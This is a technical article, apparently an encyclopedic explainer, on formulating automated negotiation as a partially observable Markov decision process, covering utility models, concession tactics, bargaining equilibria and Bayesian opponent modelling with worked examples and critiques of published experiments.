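# Modelling negotiation as a POMDP: planning and search against opponents whose aims are hidden

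## What a negotiating agent decides and what it cannot see

In automated negotiation, a computer program, usually called an agent, bargains for at least one of the parties. Interest in it has grown since the early 1980s, and its uses range from online trade and freight contracts to dividing tasks among machines. The agent must choose what to propose, whether to accept the other side's proposals, and when to walk away, without seeing the other side's preferences, limits or strategy. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a general mathematical model of such problems, in which a decision-maker acts repeatedly but has only imperfect evidence about the true state of the world. An agent that treats negotiation as a POMDP keeps a probability distribution over what the other side might want, revises it after every move, and chooses offers by their expected consequences.

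### Issues, offers and utility

A party is one side of a negotiation. Its opponent is the other party, however friendly. The parties bargain over one or more issues, such as price and delivery date, and an offer proposes a value for every issue at once. Baarslag (2016), in *Exploring the Strategy Space of Negotiating Agents*, gives the most common way of scoring an offer, linear additive utility:

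$$u(\omega) = \sum_i w_i \, e_i(\omega_i)$$

Here $\omega_i$ is the value that the offer $\omega$ gives to issue $i$, $e_i$ is the party's score for that value, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. The formula is quick to compute, but it cannot represent interactions between issues, such as when fast delivery matters only if the price includes installation.

Suppose a workshop wants to buy a machine. The price can be €8,000, €9,000 or €10,000, and delivery can take two weeks or six. The buyer is in a hurry and puts a weight of 0.6 on delivery and 0.4 on price. The seller cares mostly about money, so it puts 0.8 on price and 0.2 on delivery, and it prefers the later date. Each party scores its best value on an issue as 1, its worst as 0 and the middle price as 0.5. A price of €9,000 with delivery in two weeks is worth 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8 to the buyer and 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4 to the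 seller.

| Offer | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| €8,000, two weeks | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| €8,000, six weeks | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| €9,000, two weeks | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| €9,000, six weeks | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |
| €10,000, two weeks | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| €10,000, six weeks | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |

A party's reservation value is the utility of the worst deal it would still accept, which depends on what it could get elsewhere. If the reservation value is 0.5 for the buyer and 0.3 for the seller, only two offers are acceptable to both, two-week delivery at €9,000 and two-week delivery at €10,000, and these make up the zone of agreement. When price is the only issue, the zone is the interval from the seller's reservation price up to the buyer's. *An agenda-based framework for multi-issue negotiation* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2004) calls the width of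 this interval the price-surplus. If the seller's reservation price is higher than the buyer's, there is no zone, and the two cannot reach a deal however well they negotiate.

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome would make one party better off without making the other worse off. Two rows of the table fail this test. Both parties would gain by switching from €9,000 with delivery in six weeks to €10,000 with delivery in two weeks, though the first offer may look like a reasonable compromise. The second offer also has the largest Nash product, the product of the two utilities, which researchers often use as a measure of fairness. John Nash's original version multiplies each party's gain over having no deal. With the reservation values above, the same offer still has the largest product, at 0.05 against 0.03 for the runner-up.

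Each party sees only its own column of the table, so the buyer has to guess the seller's. Giving up fast delivery would lower the buyer's utility by 0.6 and raise the seller's by only 0.2. Raising the price from €8,000 to €10,000 would lower the buyer's utility by 0.4 and raise the seller's by 0.8. A buyer that doesn't know the seller's weights can't tell that the price concession, which hurts the buyer less, also helps the seller more.

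*Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) lists unknowns beyond the opponent's weights. It draws on a British Telecom process in which separate agents for sales, design, legal advice and surveying bargained over the work needed for a customer's quote. An agent in this setting does not know how its opponent values outcomes, how it reasons or what constraints it is under. It also does not know at the outset whether any agreement is possible.

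The rules of the exchange, by contrast, are common knowledge. Under the alternating-offers protocol, the parties take turns to accept the standing offer, make a counter-offer or leave. This protocol and private additive utilities are still the usual starting point. For example, *Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) applies both to bargaining between a person and a program. For three or more parties, *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) describes the most widely adopted extension, in which any party may accept the latest offer or make a new one.

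The agent may also face a deadline, set as a number of rounds or a clock time. In Baarslag's set-up, both parties get nothing if it passes without a deal. There may also be a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the payoff once for each round of delay. At 0.9 per round, a deal worth 0.8 today is worth 0.8 × 0.9³, or about 0.58, three rounds from now, so the buyer in the example should take an offer worth 0.6 today rather than wait three rounds for 0.8. Without a deadline or a discount factor, as Baarslag points out, neither party has any incentive to accept, and an agent could keep making proposals just to learn the opponent's preferences.

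### Conceding on a fixed schedule

The simplest negotiating agents ignore most of what they cannot see. They begin with an ambitious demand and lower it along a curve that depends only on the clock. Faratin and colleagues gave these time-dependent tactics their standard form. For a buyer bargaining over price alone, with opening price $p_0$, reservation price $r$ and deadline $T$, the offer at time $t$ is

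$$p(t) = p_0 + \alpha(t)\,(r - p_0), \qquad \alpha(t) = k + (1-k)\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The constant $k$ sets how close the first offer is to the reservation price; at $k = 0$ the buyer starts from $p_0$. The exponent controls when the buyer concedes. With $\beta$ below 1 the tactic is called "Boulware", and the buyer barely moves until time has almost run out, then concedes quickly. With $\beta$ above 1 it is called a "conceder", and the buyer makes most of its concessions early. If a buyer opens at €6,000 and will pay at most €10,000, then halfway to the deadline it offers about €6,125 if $\beta$ is 0.2, €8,000 if $\beta$ is 1, and about €9,480 if $\beta$ is 5.

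The agent accepts any offer that scores higher than the counter-offer the curve tells it to send next. Faratin and colleagues also defined tactics that respond to a dwindling resource other than time, and tit-for-tat tactics that imitate the opponent's concessions. A strategy in their sense can combine several tactics and change their weights as the negotiation goes on.

Faratin and colleagues then played nine groups of tactics against one another over a single price, in 200 randomly generated environments. They expected Boulware agents to earn the most when deadlines were long, but tactics that conceded at a roughly even rate earned more. Boulware agents did very well from the deals they made but made significantly fewer of them. They also exchanged the most messages, and once the experimenters charged for each message, Boulware agents fell behind the conceders they had beaten before. The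 experimenters attributed the failed prediction to the mix of tactics in the population, because very rigid agents do badly when many of the others are rigid too. Any ranking of this kind can therefore change with the mix of opponents.

With several issues, the same curve can set a target utility, and the agent proposes an offer close to that target. The curve determines how much the agent concedes but not on which issue, and the basic version picks at random among offers that suit the agent equally well. Without an opponent model, the agent can't judge which offers the other side would prefer. If the workshop's reservation value were lower and its target had fallen to 0.4, it would propose €8,000 with delivery in six weeks, which the seller would refuse, although €10,000 with delivery in two weeks is better for both.

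Even so, this is the baseline that a planning agent has to beat, since it needs almost no computation and no assumptions about the opponent. The gains from more sophisticated designs can be uneven. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) tested nine negotiators in a simulated freight market, including a rule-based agent whose acceptance threshold falls as its turns run out. All nine bargained at once, as shippers and as carriers, and a matching procedure then decided which of the agreed deals went ahead. Among carriers in a balanced market, three more elaborate designs tied for first: one trained by imitation, one by reinforcement learning, and one that chose prices by maximising expected utility. No design led in every condition. The reinforcement learner beat all eight rivals when carriers were scarce, but when shippers were scarce its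 match rate fell from 62% to 16%. It had trained only on isolated negotiations, with no rivals competing for the same customers.

### Equilibrium, or a model of the opponent

To do better than a schedule, an agent has to take the opponent into account, and there are two established ways to do this.

Game theory treats both parties alike and looks for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. The classic result for alternating offers is that of Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*. Two players divide a pie of size 1 and take turns to propose a split; their discount factors are $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$. Let $x$ be the share player 1 keeps when proposing and $y$ the share player 2 keeps when proposing. By refusing, player 2 could get $y$ one round later, which is worth $\delta_2 y$ now. Player 1 therefore has to leave exactly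 that much on the table and no more, so $1 - x = \delta_2 y$. The same reasoning in the other direction gives $1 - y = \delta_1 x$. Solving the pair,

$$x = \frac{1-\delta_2}{1-\delta_1\delta_2}$$

If both discount factors are 0.9, the first proposer gets about 53% of the pie. If player 2 is less patient, with a discount factor of 0.8, the proposer gets about 71%. Player 2 accepts at once, because waiting would bring nothing better. Rubinstein proved that this is the only division at which neither player can gain by deviating at any point in the game. He also showed that if players pay a fixed cost per round instead of discounting, a first proposer with the lower cost takes everything.

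The derivation works because each player knows the other's discount factor. For cases where they do not, John Harsanyi proposed in the 1960s assigning each player a type, which stands for everything private about that player. A chance move at the start of the game draws the types from a probability distribution that all players know. Each player therefore has beliefs about the other's type and knows what the other believes about its own. Fatima and colleagues object that this is seldom realistic, because agents mostly learn about opponents from earlier encounters, and the opponent has no access to what they have learned. In their own model, they keep each agent's beliefs private and still look for an equilibrium.

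Decision theory analyses a negotiation from one agent's side instead of treating both sides symmetrically. The agent has a probabilistic model of how the opponent behaves and uses it to decide what to do. Zeng and Sycara (1998), in *Bayesian learning in negotiation*, argue for this approach. A rational negotiator has to consider what the opponent will probably do, which depends on what the opponent expects the negotiator to do, which depends in turn on what the opponent thinks the negotiator expects, and so on. They call this the "outguessing regress". They say game theorists avoid it by making strong assumptions. These assumptions, which few real negotiations come close to meeting, are that everyone knows who the players are, what options each one has and how each one values risk and payoff, and that it is common knowledge that all of them are fully rational.

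Their alternative starts from the observation that the regress is endless only for reasoners with unlimited computing power, which real agents lack. So in Bazaar, their negotiation model, an agent simply holds beliefs about opponent traits such as reservation price and negotiating style, updates them by Bayes' rule as offers arrive, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff.

The argument from limited capacity shows that the regress stops somewhere, but not that it stops after one step. An opponent with modest resources can still consider what the agent has inferred from its offers, and can make a stubborn offer to mislead the agent. Zeng and Sycara concede that Bazaar ignores some of the strategic side of the game. In exchange, they get a problem that one agent can try to solve by itself, without any guarantee that the opponent is rational or plays an equilibrium.

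### Markov decision processes and hidden states

The general theory of such one-agent problems starts from the easier case, in which nothing is hidden. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define a Markov decision process, or MDP, by a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. The word "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, so earlier history adds nothing. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. If $\gamma$ is the discount factor and the process has no fixed end, the value of a state under the best policy satisfies

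$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

The best action maximises the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. If the process ends after a known number of steps, the best policy also depends on how many are left. An agent on its last step, such as a negotiator at a deadline, usually acts quite differently from one with many steps left.

A POMDP is an MDP in which the agent cannot see the state. After each action it receives an observation $o$ from a set $\Omega$, with probability $O(s',a,o)$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The agent keeps a belief $b$, a probability for every state, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

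$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o) \sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\, b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum predicts how likely each state is after the action. Multiplying by $O$ then gives more weight to the states that fit the observation, and dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a robot in a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot in the opposite direction, but if a wall blocks its way, it stays put. At first the robot considers squares 1, 2 and 4 equally likely. After it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief becomes 0.10 for square 1 and 0.45 each for squares 2 and 4. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, the figures are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the robot is fairly sure it is in square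 4 even though it has only seen squares that look identical.

A correctly computed belief holds everything in the past that is relevant to the future, so the agent can discard the history and use a policy that maps beliefs to actions. The policy needs the whole belief, not just the most likely state, because a very uncertain agent may do better to gather information first, even if that lowers its immediate reward. The framework treats gathering information like any other action. Every action can change the state, earn a reward and reveal something, and the optimal policy weighs all three effects together.

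All of this assumes a complete and correct model of the transitions, observations and rewards. An engineer can measure how often a robot's wheels slip and include that in the transition model. In a negotiation, the transitions depend on how the opponent behaves, and the opponent has good reason to be hard to predict.

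## Writing a negotiation down as a POMDP

To write a negotiation down as a POMDP, a modeller has to replace the opponent with a rule for how it responds. In *Towards General Negotiation Strategies with End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Renting, Moerland and colleagues (2024) describe alternating-offers bargaining as a partially observable stochastic game, in which each agent has its own observations and rewards, and the success of one agent's policy depends on the policy of the other. If the modeller fixes the opponent's policy except for some hidden features, the opponent becomes part of the environment and the game becomes a decision problem for one agent.

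Let $\theta$ be the opponent's type, and let $x$ be everything the agent can see, such as the offers so far and the round. An opponent model $M(o \mid \theta, x, a)$ gives the probability that an opponent of type $\theta$ replies with $o$ after the agent takes action $a$. A bookkeeping rule $f(x,a,o)$ adds the action and the reply to the record. A state of the POMDP is then a pair $(\theta, x)$, and the transition function is

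$$T\big((\theta,x),\,a,\,(\theta,x')\big) = \sum_{o\,:\,f(x,a,o)=x'} M(o \mid \theta, x, a)$$

with probability 0 for any change of type. The agent's possible moves make up the action set $A$, and the opponent's possible replies make up the observation set $\Omega$. The reward $R$ is what the agent earns from a deal, less any cost of bargaining. The observation function is trivial, because $x'$ already contains the reply. Only $\theta$ is uncertain, so the belief needs just one probability per type, however many offers and rounds there are.

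### What goes into the state

*Learning to Sell* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a full formulation for a seller that bargains with several buyers at once, each of whom will buy at most one product. The state has six parts. One is hidden from the seller, a table of what each buyer would pay for each product. The seller sees the other five: the public catalogue, its own costs, the dialogue so far, a structured record of offers and of which buyers are still active, and the number of messages it has left. The table, catalogue and costs stay fixed, and the other three parts change after every exchange.

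A type can contain much more than a reservation price. In *PrefBench* (Lei, 2026), a seller negotiates the price of a bundle of car options with a simulated buyer. The buyer's hidden traits include patience, price sensitivity, a tendency to make tough counter-offers, a threshold for walking away and a weight for each kind of feature. The seller sees only a rough profile, which includes the buyer's age band, income band and main use for the car. The simulator generates the hidden traits from this profile, so the seller can reasonably base its starting belief on it. The traits stay fixed during a negotiation, but the buyer's willingness to pay falls as the buyer tires and has a random component in every round. The seller would therefore do better to treat the traits as the type and derive the buyer's limit from the traits and the round than to model the limit as one fixed number.

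The modeller also has to decide how much of the past to keep. The Markov property requires $x$ to contain whatever the opponent's next reply depends on. If the opponent reacts only to the latest offers and the clock, $x$ needs only those. A tit-for-tat opponent reacts to the size of the agent's last concession, so $x$ needs at least the agent's last two offers. Liu and colleagues keep the whole dialogue. Renting and colleagues keep a summary: the latest offers, the progress towards the deadline, and how often each side has proposed each value of each issue. They chose the summary to save computation and suggest that a network with a memory of the full history might have done better.

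Some formulations have no hidden type. *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* (Guy, Homolová and Gaj, 2022) uses an ordinary MDP for a repeated game in which two players each demand a share of a sum of money and get nothing if their demands total more than is available. The transition model is the opponent model, and the player learns it by counting how often each reaction followed each combination of state and action. *A Multistage Fuzzy Decision Approach for Modelling Adaptive Negotiation Strategies* (Richter, Klusch and Kowalczyk) treats the opponent's offers as the states and the agent's own offers as the actions. It builds the transitions from only two past negotiations, giving more weight to the one that is more similar to the current opponent's offers.

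With counting, the modeller does not have to guess in advance what kinds of opponent exist, but filling a large table takes many encounters. With types, a single reply can change the agent's predictions for every later situation. The two past negotiations of Richter and colleagues work much like two types, although they are weighted by similarity rather than probability.

### Actions and observations

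Nearly every formulation lets the agent make an offer, accept one or leave. In Renting and colleagues' model, the agent chooses whether to accept and, if not, picks a value for each issue. In Liu and colleagues' model, the seller also chooses which buyer to address and can quote prices for several products in one message. It can send seven messages in total to three buyers, and at most three to any one of them, so each message to one buyer leaves fewer for the others.

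A question can be an action too. It leaves the standing offers unchanged and earns no immediate reward, but it uses up a round and brings a reply. The reply is useful only if different types would answer differently. Offers can also reveal information, since a high price tests how much a buyer can pay. *Monte-Carlo Planning for Socially Aligned Agents using Bayesian Affect Control Theory* describes a social version, in which an agent may briefly act in a way that fits the situation badly in order to find out who it is dealing with.

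Counter-offers are the easiest observations to model because they are numbers, while messages are harder. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) keeps a finite list of hypotheses about the opponent's preferences, uses a language model to extract evidence from messages, and combines it with the evidence from offers. The opponent model has to give the probability of any observation, whether an offer or a message, under each opponent type. A seller can falsely claim without penalty that delivery matters most, so the model has to allow for sellers who do.

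Offers can also be uninformative. When language models play buyers, their opening bids tend to follow their hidden valuations, which a seller could exploit. For each buyer, Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the prices in the opening bid, with 50% probability, with random ones between 25% and 30% of the list price, so the seller had to learn about the buyers from the rest of the conversation.

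### Transitions, rewards and endings

A modeller can write the opponent model as explicit probabilities or supply a simulator that produces replies. The PrefBench buyer follows explicit rules. It accepts any price up to its current willingness to pay. If the price is higher, it walks away with a probability that depends on the gap and its hidden traits, and otherwise it rejects the offer or counters. The buyers of Liu and colleagues are language models with private valuations in their instructions. A planner can sample replies from such a buyer but does not have the probability of every possible reply. This rules out exact planning methods, which need those probabilities, but still allows simulation, which needs only samples.

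The reward usually comes at the end of the negotiation. In PrefBench it is the agreed price minus the cost of the options, or zero if there is no deal within five rounds. Lei tested language models as sellers, without any training for the task, in 7,500 negotiations. They reached a deal more than 99% of the time, so they would have scored very well if the reward had been for agreement instead of profit. But the best of them earned an average of only $6,749, compared with $6,572 for a seller that priced at random and $14,774 for a simple concession rule.

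A payoff of zero for no deal, which Renting and colleagues also use, suits a party that has no alternative. The workshop in the earlier example had a reservation value of 0.5, so its payoff for leaving or running out of time should be 0.5. If that payoff were zero, a planner would accept a deal worth 0.1 in the last round.

Liu and colleagues divide the seller's profit by what the seller would have earned by selling the whole catalogue at list prices, and they give no credit for anything above the list price. The negotiation ends when the seller has sold everything, no buyers remain active, the messages run out or the seller quits. It also ends, with a reward of −1, if the seller breaks a rule, for example by quoting a price below cost. The penalty is meant to train a language model to follow the rules.

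### A two-price example

A small example of bargaining with one-sided offers shows all the components together. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (2014) defines this as bargaining in which the seller posts a price each round and the buyer accepts or rejects it, until there is a sale. Suppose a seller whose cost is 0 has two rounds and can ask 60 or 100 in each. The buyer's reservation price is 100 with probability $p$ and 60 otherwise, and the buyer accepts any price up to that amount. The discount factor is 0.9.

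The POMDP has six states. Four combine a reservation price with a round, and the other two are "deal" and "no deal", where the negotiation is over. The actions are to ask 60 and to ask 100, and the observations are "accept" and "reject". The table gives the next state and the immediate reward.

| State | Ask 60 | Ask 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation price 60, round 1 | Deal, reward 60 | Reservation price 60, round 2, reward 0 |
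| Reservation price 100, round 1 | Deal, reward 60 | Deal, reward 100 |
| Reservation price 60, round 2 | Deal, reward 60 | No deal, reward 0 |
| Reservation price 100, round 2 | Deal, reward 60 | Deal, reward 100 |

The seller observes "accept" exactly when the next state is "deal". At the start, the seller's belief puts probability $p$ on the second row and $1-p$ on the first. Discounted to round 1, a sale in round 2 is worth 0.9 times its price, which is 54 or 90. The seller has to choose a first price, and a second price to ask if the buyer rejects the first.

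In this example, every probability in the opponent model is zero or one. Both types accept 60, so asking 60 reveals nothing about the buyer, while asking 100 reveals the type completely. This assumes that the buyer accepts any price up to its limit. A buyer with a reservation price of 100 who expected the price to drop might reject 100 and wait. The model would then need a probability for that rejection, and a rejection would no longer prove that the buyer's limit is 60.

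### How quickly the model grows

Realistic versions are much larger. Suppose that two parties bargain over a price between €8,000 and €10,000 in steps of €100, which gives 21 levels. If the state contains one of 4 opponent types, the agent's latest price, the opponent's latest price and one of 20 rounds, the number of states is

$$4 \times 21 \times 21 \times 20 = 35{,}280$$

A second issue with 21 values would give each side 441 possible offers and raise the number of states to about 15.6 million. Even with one issue, if the state kept every offer instead of the latest pair, a full 20-round negotiation would have about $10^{53}$ possible records for each opponent type. A finer description of the opponent also adds states. For example, combining 21 possible reservation prices with 4 bargaining styles gives 84 types and, with one issue, 740,880 states.

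A coarser price grid with steps of €200 would reduce the original 35,280 states to 9,680, though the best price could then be up to €100 away from the nearest one on the grid. The modeller can also use the fact that most of the state is visible. The 35,280 states consist of 8,820 visible situations with 4 types in each, so a belief needs only 4 probabilities, instead of the 35,280 that a program would have to keep if it treated the whole state as hidden.

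### Bazaar's ten parts

Planning against a modelled opponent is older than these examples. Zeng and Sycara defined their Bazaar model in 1998 as a list of ten parts. They called it a sequential decision-making model rather than a POMDP, but most of the parts have a direct counterpart in a POMDP.

| Part | Meaning in Bazaar | Counterpart in a POMDP |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | The players | The agent, with the others as part of the environment |
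| $M$ | The issues | Part of the definition of an offer |
| $\Delta$ | The possible values of the issues | The possible offers |
| $A$ | All offers, plus "accept" and "quit" | Actions, and observations when others take them |
| $H$ | Histories, meaning sequences of moves | Visible part of the state |
| $Q$ | The rule for whose turn it is | Visible part of the state |
| $\Omega$ | Facts that players may be unsure of | Hidden part of the state |
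| $P$ | Each player's probabilities for $\Omega$ after each history | Belief |
| $C$ | The cost of each action, such as delay | Negative reward |
| $\succeq$ | Each player's preferences over final outcomes | Reward at the end |

In Bazaar, $\Omega$ stands for the unknowns, whereas in a POMDP it usually stands for the set of observations. The unknowns can include the traits of other players, outside conditions such as interest rates and the supply of a product, and how another player would perceive a particular action. Zeng and Sycara do not specify how to work out the last of these.

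Player $i$, having made $k$ offers and seen history $h$, values its position by the recursion

$$V_{i,k}(h) = \begin{cases} E_i(h) & \text{if } h \text{ ends the negotiation} \\[4pt] \displaystyle\max_{a \in A_i} \Big\{ -C_{i,h,a} + \int_{\Omega} V_{i,k+1}(h,a)\, P_{h,i}(\omega)\, d\omega \Big\} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $E_i(h)$ is the player's evaluation of the outcome, given its beliefs about the unknowns, $A_i$ is the set of actions open to the player, and $(h,a)$ is the history with action $a$ added.

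The second line goes directly from the player's action to its next decision, with no term for the opponent's reply. To compute the value, one has to add the reply. Dropping the indices for the player and the step, this gives

$$V(h) = \max_{a} \Big\{ -C_{h,a} + \sum_{o} \Big[ \int_{\Omega} M(o \mid \omega, h, a)\, P_h(\omega)\, d\omega \Big] V(h,a,o) \Big\}$$

The expression in square brackets is the probability of reply $o$, averaged over everything the agent considers possible. With this addition, the recursion is the value equation of a POMDP. Zeng and Sycara did not solve this equation in their experiment. Their learning agents used a fixed formula to place each offer between their own reservation price and their estimate of the opponent's.

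### Learning the transitions from transcripts

In Bazaar, the modeller must supply the probabilities of the opponent's replies. PAN, a POMDP-based agent from 2013 that Sycara and Praveen Paruchuri both worked on, takes them from records of negotiations between people. Its designers wanted it to handle negotiators from different cultures. They gave it actions for seeking and providing information as well as making offers, because people also state and justify their preferences when they negotiate.

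Free conversation has far too many possible sentences for a transition table, so the designers used transcripts in which each remark is coded into one of a few categories. Earlier experiments had shown that such codes can reveal cultural differences between negotiators. The designers considered the transition function a key difficulty and showed that they could build it from these coded transcripts. *Identifying Culture and Leveraging Cultural Differences for Negotiation Agents* (2012) addresses the related inference problem of identifying a negotiator's culture from a transcript. In a POMDP, culture would be the opponent's type.

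Transcripts are evidence of how people respond, but only to the moves other people made in those negotiations. If a program bargains in a way that no human in the data did, the transcripts are little help in predicting how a person will respond.

*Inferring Personality Types for Better Automated Negotiation* (Pucha and Paruchuri, 2020) uses the same approach with personality instead of culture. It distinguishes four types. Individualists care about their own outcome, cooperators about both sides' outcomes, and altruists about the other side's. Competitors want to beat the other side by as much as possible.

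Pucha and Paruchuri's data come from IAGO, a platform on which a player negotiates with a program by choosing from a fixed list of remarks. The task was to divide bars of gold, bars of iron and shipments of bananas and spices. A clustering algorithm grouped the remarks by their wording, and they labelled the five groups as giving information, repeating a proposal, conceding, agreeing and finishing. The platform also reports whether the player looks happy, sad, angry or surprised. Combining the five codes with the four emotions gives 20 possible observations, and a sixth code, for doing nothing, brings the total to 21.

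The state has six components: the opponent's type, each side's current proposal, the agent's action and the opponent's last two actions. The discount factor is 0.95.

Pucha and Paruchuri collected 30 transcripts for each type and used 20 to build the model and 10 to test it. In the main test, the model chose between two types, so guessing would score 50%. It started with a belief of 50% in each, and a classification counted as correct if the belief in the true type ended above 50%. Altruists were the easiest to recognise, with an accuracy above 70% in every pairing. Accuracy was above 60% for cooperators, but only 50% to 60% for individualists and competitors. It improved for all four types when the model distinguished one type from the other three combined.

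The test set is too small for much confidence in the middling results. If each pairing used all 20 test transcripts of its two types, a model guessing at random would get at least 12 right (60%) about a quarter of the time and at least 14 right (70%) about 6% of the time. The result for altruists is more convincing because it held in all three of their pairings. The low scores for individualists and competitors are unsurprising, since both resist conceding and differ mainly in motive. An agent that treats them alike may lose little if they also respond to offers in the same way.

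The labels are a deeper problem, because nobody measured the players' personalities independently. Pucha and Paruchuri write that the data had no personality labels, so they added them by hand. A player who kept agreeing without much bargaining was labelled an altruist, and the model then identified altruists from the same kind of behaviour. They also write that the transcripts for each type came from role play. Either way, the model learned to recognise a style that someone had assigned or acted out.

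Pucha and Paruchuri also made the reward depend on the opponent's type. Conceding earns a low reward with individualists, cooperators and competitors and a high one with altruists. In an ordinary negotiation model, the opponent's type affects the agent's payoff only through what the opponent does, so a given price is worth the same whoever pays it. They report that the agent earns more when it uses the reward function for the correct type, but the totals they compare were calculated with different reward functions, so the comparison cannot establish that the agent would get better deals.

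The classification test also involved no planning. Pucha and Paruchuri switched off the rewards and the policy, fed in the recorded actions of both sides and looked only at the final belief. This is a fair test of whether the model can recognise a style in a finished conversation, but it cannot show whether an agent that chose its own questions and offers would learn faster, or whether knowing the type would help it bargain.

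The agent's own conduct seems to affect what it can learn. *Effect of emotion and personality types in human agent automated negotiations*, a follow-up by the same two researchers, varied the emotion the agent displayed. In the initial results, when the agent was angry instead of happy, the lowest accuracy fell from 70% to 55% for cooperators and from 60% to 50% for competitors, but rose from 70% to 75% for altruists.

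## Building the opponent model and updating the belief

If the opponent's type never changes and the agent can see everything else in the state, the general POMDP update becomes short. When action $a$ in the visible situation $x$ brings the reply $o$, the agent's new belief in type $\theta$ is

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{M(o \mid \theta, x, a)\, b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} M(o \mid \theta', x, a)\, b(\theta')}$$

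The denominator is the probability that the agent gave to the reply before it arrived. The formula is easy to apply, but it's hard to choose $M$, the assumed probability of each reply from each type, and a bad choice produces wrong beliefs even if the agent computes them correctly. The agent also has little evidence for correcting a bad choice, since a single offer reveals little and there are few offers to learn from. *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning* (Hindriks and Tykhonov, 2008) puts the usual number of moves before an agreement at about 5 to 30.

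### One price and two possible limits

Zeng and Sycara work through a very small case. A buyer thinks that the supplier's reservation price is either 100 or 90 dollars and gives each a probability of 0.5. The buyer also knows that suppliers usually ask for about 17% more than their limit. An ask of 117 is exactly 17% above 100, so the buyer gives it a probability of 0.30 if the limit is 100 and only 0.05 if the limit is 90. The supplier then asks for 117, and the belief in a limit of 100 becomes

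$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.30}{0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.05} = 0.857$$

The buyer in this example always proposes its average estimate of the limit, so its next proposal rises from 95 to 98.57 (0.857 × 100 + 0.143 × 90).

With equal starting beliefs, only the ratio of the two likelihoods matters, which here is six to one. If the buyer had assumed 0.15 instead of 0.05, the same ask would have raised its belief to 0.667 and its proposal to 96.67. Nothing in the negotiation so far shows which figure is right.

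Proposing the average limit, 98.57, also wastes much of what the buyer has learned. A supplier with a limit of 100 refuses it, and one with a limit of 90 would have accepted less. Suppose this is the last round and the goods are worth 120 to the buyer. Offering 100 earns 20 for certain. Offering 90 earns 30 with probability 0.143, an expected gain of about 4, and offering 98.57 has an expected gain of only about 3. A planner therefore has to use the probability of each limit rather than the average limit.

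### What learning changed in Bazaar

Zeng and Sycara tested learning agents in 500 random negotiations over a price between 0 and 100. They drew the supplier's limit from 0 to 49 and the buyer's from 50 to 100, so a deal was always possible. An agent that did not learn changed its previous offer by 1.5% each turn and considered only its own limit. A learning agent kept a probability for each of its opponent's 101 possible limits. It started with an optimistic guess and assumed the opponent's offers would be about 17% away from the opponent's limit.

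| Who learns | Joint utility | Proposals exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.22 | 24 |
| Neither | 0.18 | 34 |
| Only the buyer | 0.15 | 28 |

Joint utility here is the product of the two parties' gains, divided by the square of the width of the zone of agreement. If the buyer captures a share $s$ of the zone, joint utility is $s(1-s)$, which is highest, at 0.25, when the parties split the zone evenly. When price is the only issue, the parties' combined gain is the same at every price in the zone, so joint utility measures only how evenly they divide it. If all deals were alike, a score of 0.22 would mean a split of about 67 to 33, and 0.15 a split of about 82 to 18.

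One-sided learning could therefore lower joint utility and still help the learner. A buyer that learned alone did consistently better for itself than a buyer facing another learner. Zeng and Sycara suspect that the lone learner estimated the supplier's limit well and exploited a supplier that could not do the same. They did not test this explanation, and the supplier's fixed concessions did not follow the 17% rule that the buyer used to interpret them. The buyer might instead have gained by conceding more slowly.

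Anyone repeating the experiment may also need to correct the printed offer rule, because its weights are probably reversed. It puts a weight of 0.9 on the agent's own limit and 0.1 on its estimate of the opponent's. A buyer following it would open close to the most it could pay, and most negotiations would end almost at once instead of after 24 proposals.

### Learning what the opponent values

With several issues, the agent has to learn a whole utility function. Hindriks and Tykhonov make this manageable by restricting the possibilities. They assume the opponent's utility is additive and consider every possible ranking of the issues. With $n$ issues, a ranking gives each issue the weight $2r/(n(n+1))$, where $r$ is $n$ for the most important issue and 1 for the least, so three issues have weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. On each issue, the opponent's score may rise steadily with the value, fall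 steadily, or peak at some value and fall on both sides. A type is one ranking and one such shape for each issue.

The agent sees the opponent's offers but not how much the opponent values them. Hindriks and Tykhonov fill this gap by assuming a steady concession, in which offer number $t$, counting from 0, is worth about $1 - 0.05t$ to the opponent. If $u_\theta(o_t)$ is the offer's utility under type $\theta$, the likelihood is

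$$M(o_t \mid \theta) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\big(u_\theta(o_t) - (1 - 0.05t)\big)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The number $\sigma$ expresses how loosely the agent expects the opponent to follow this schedule.

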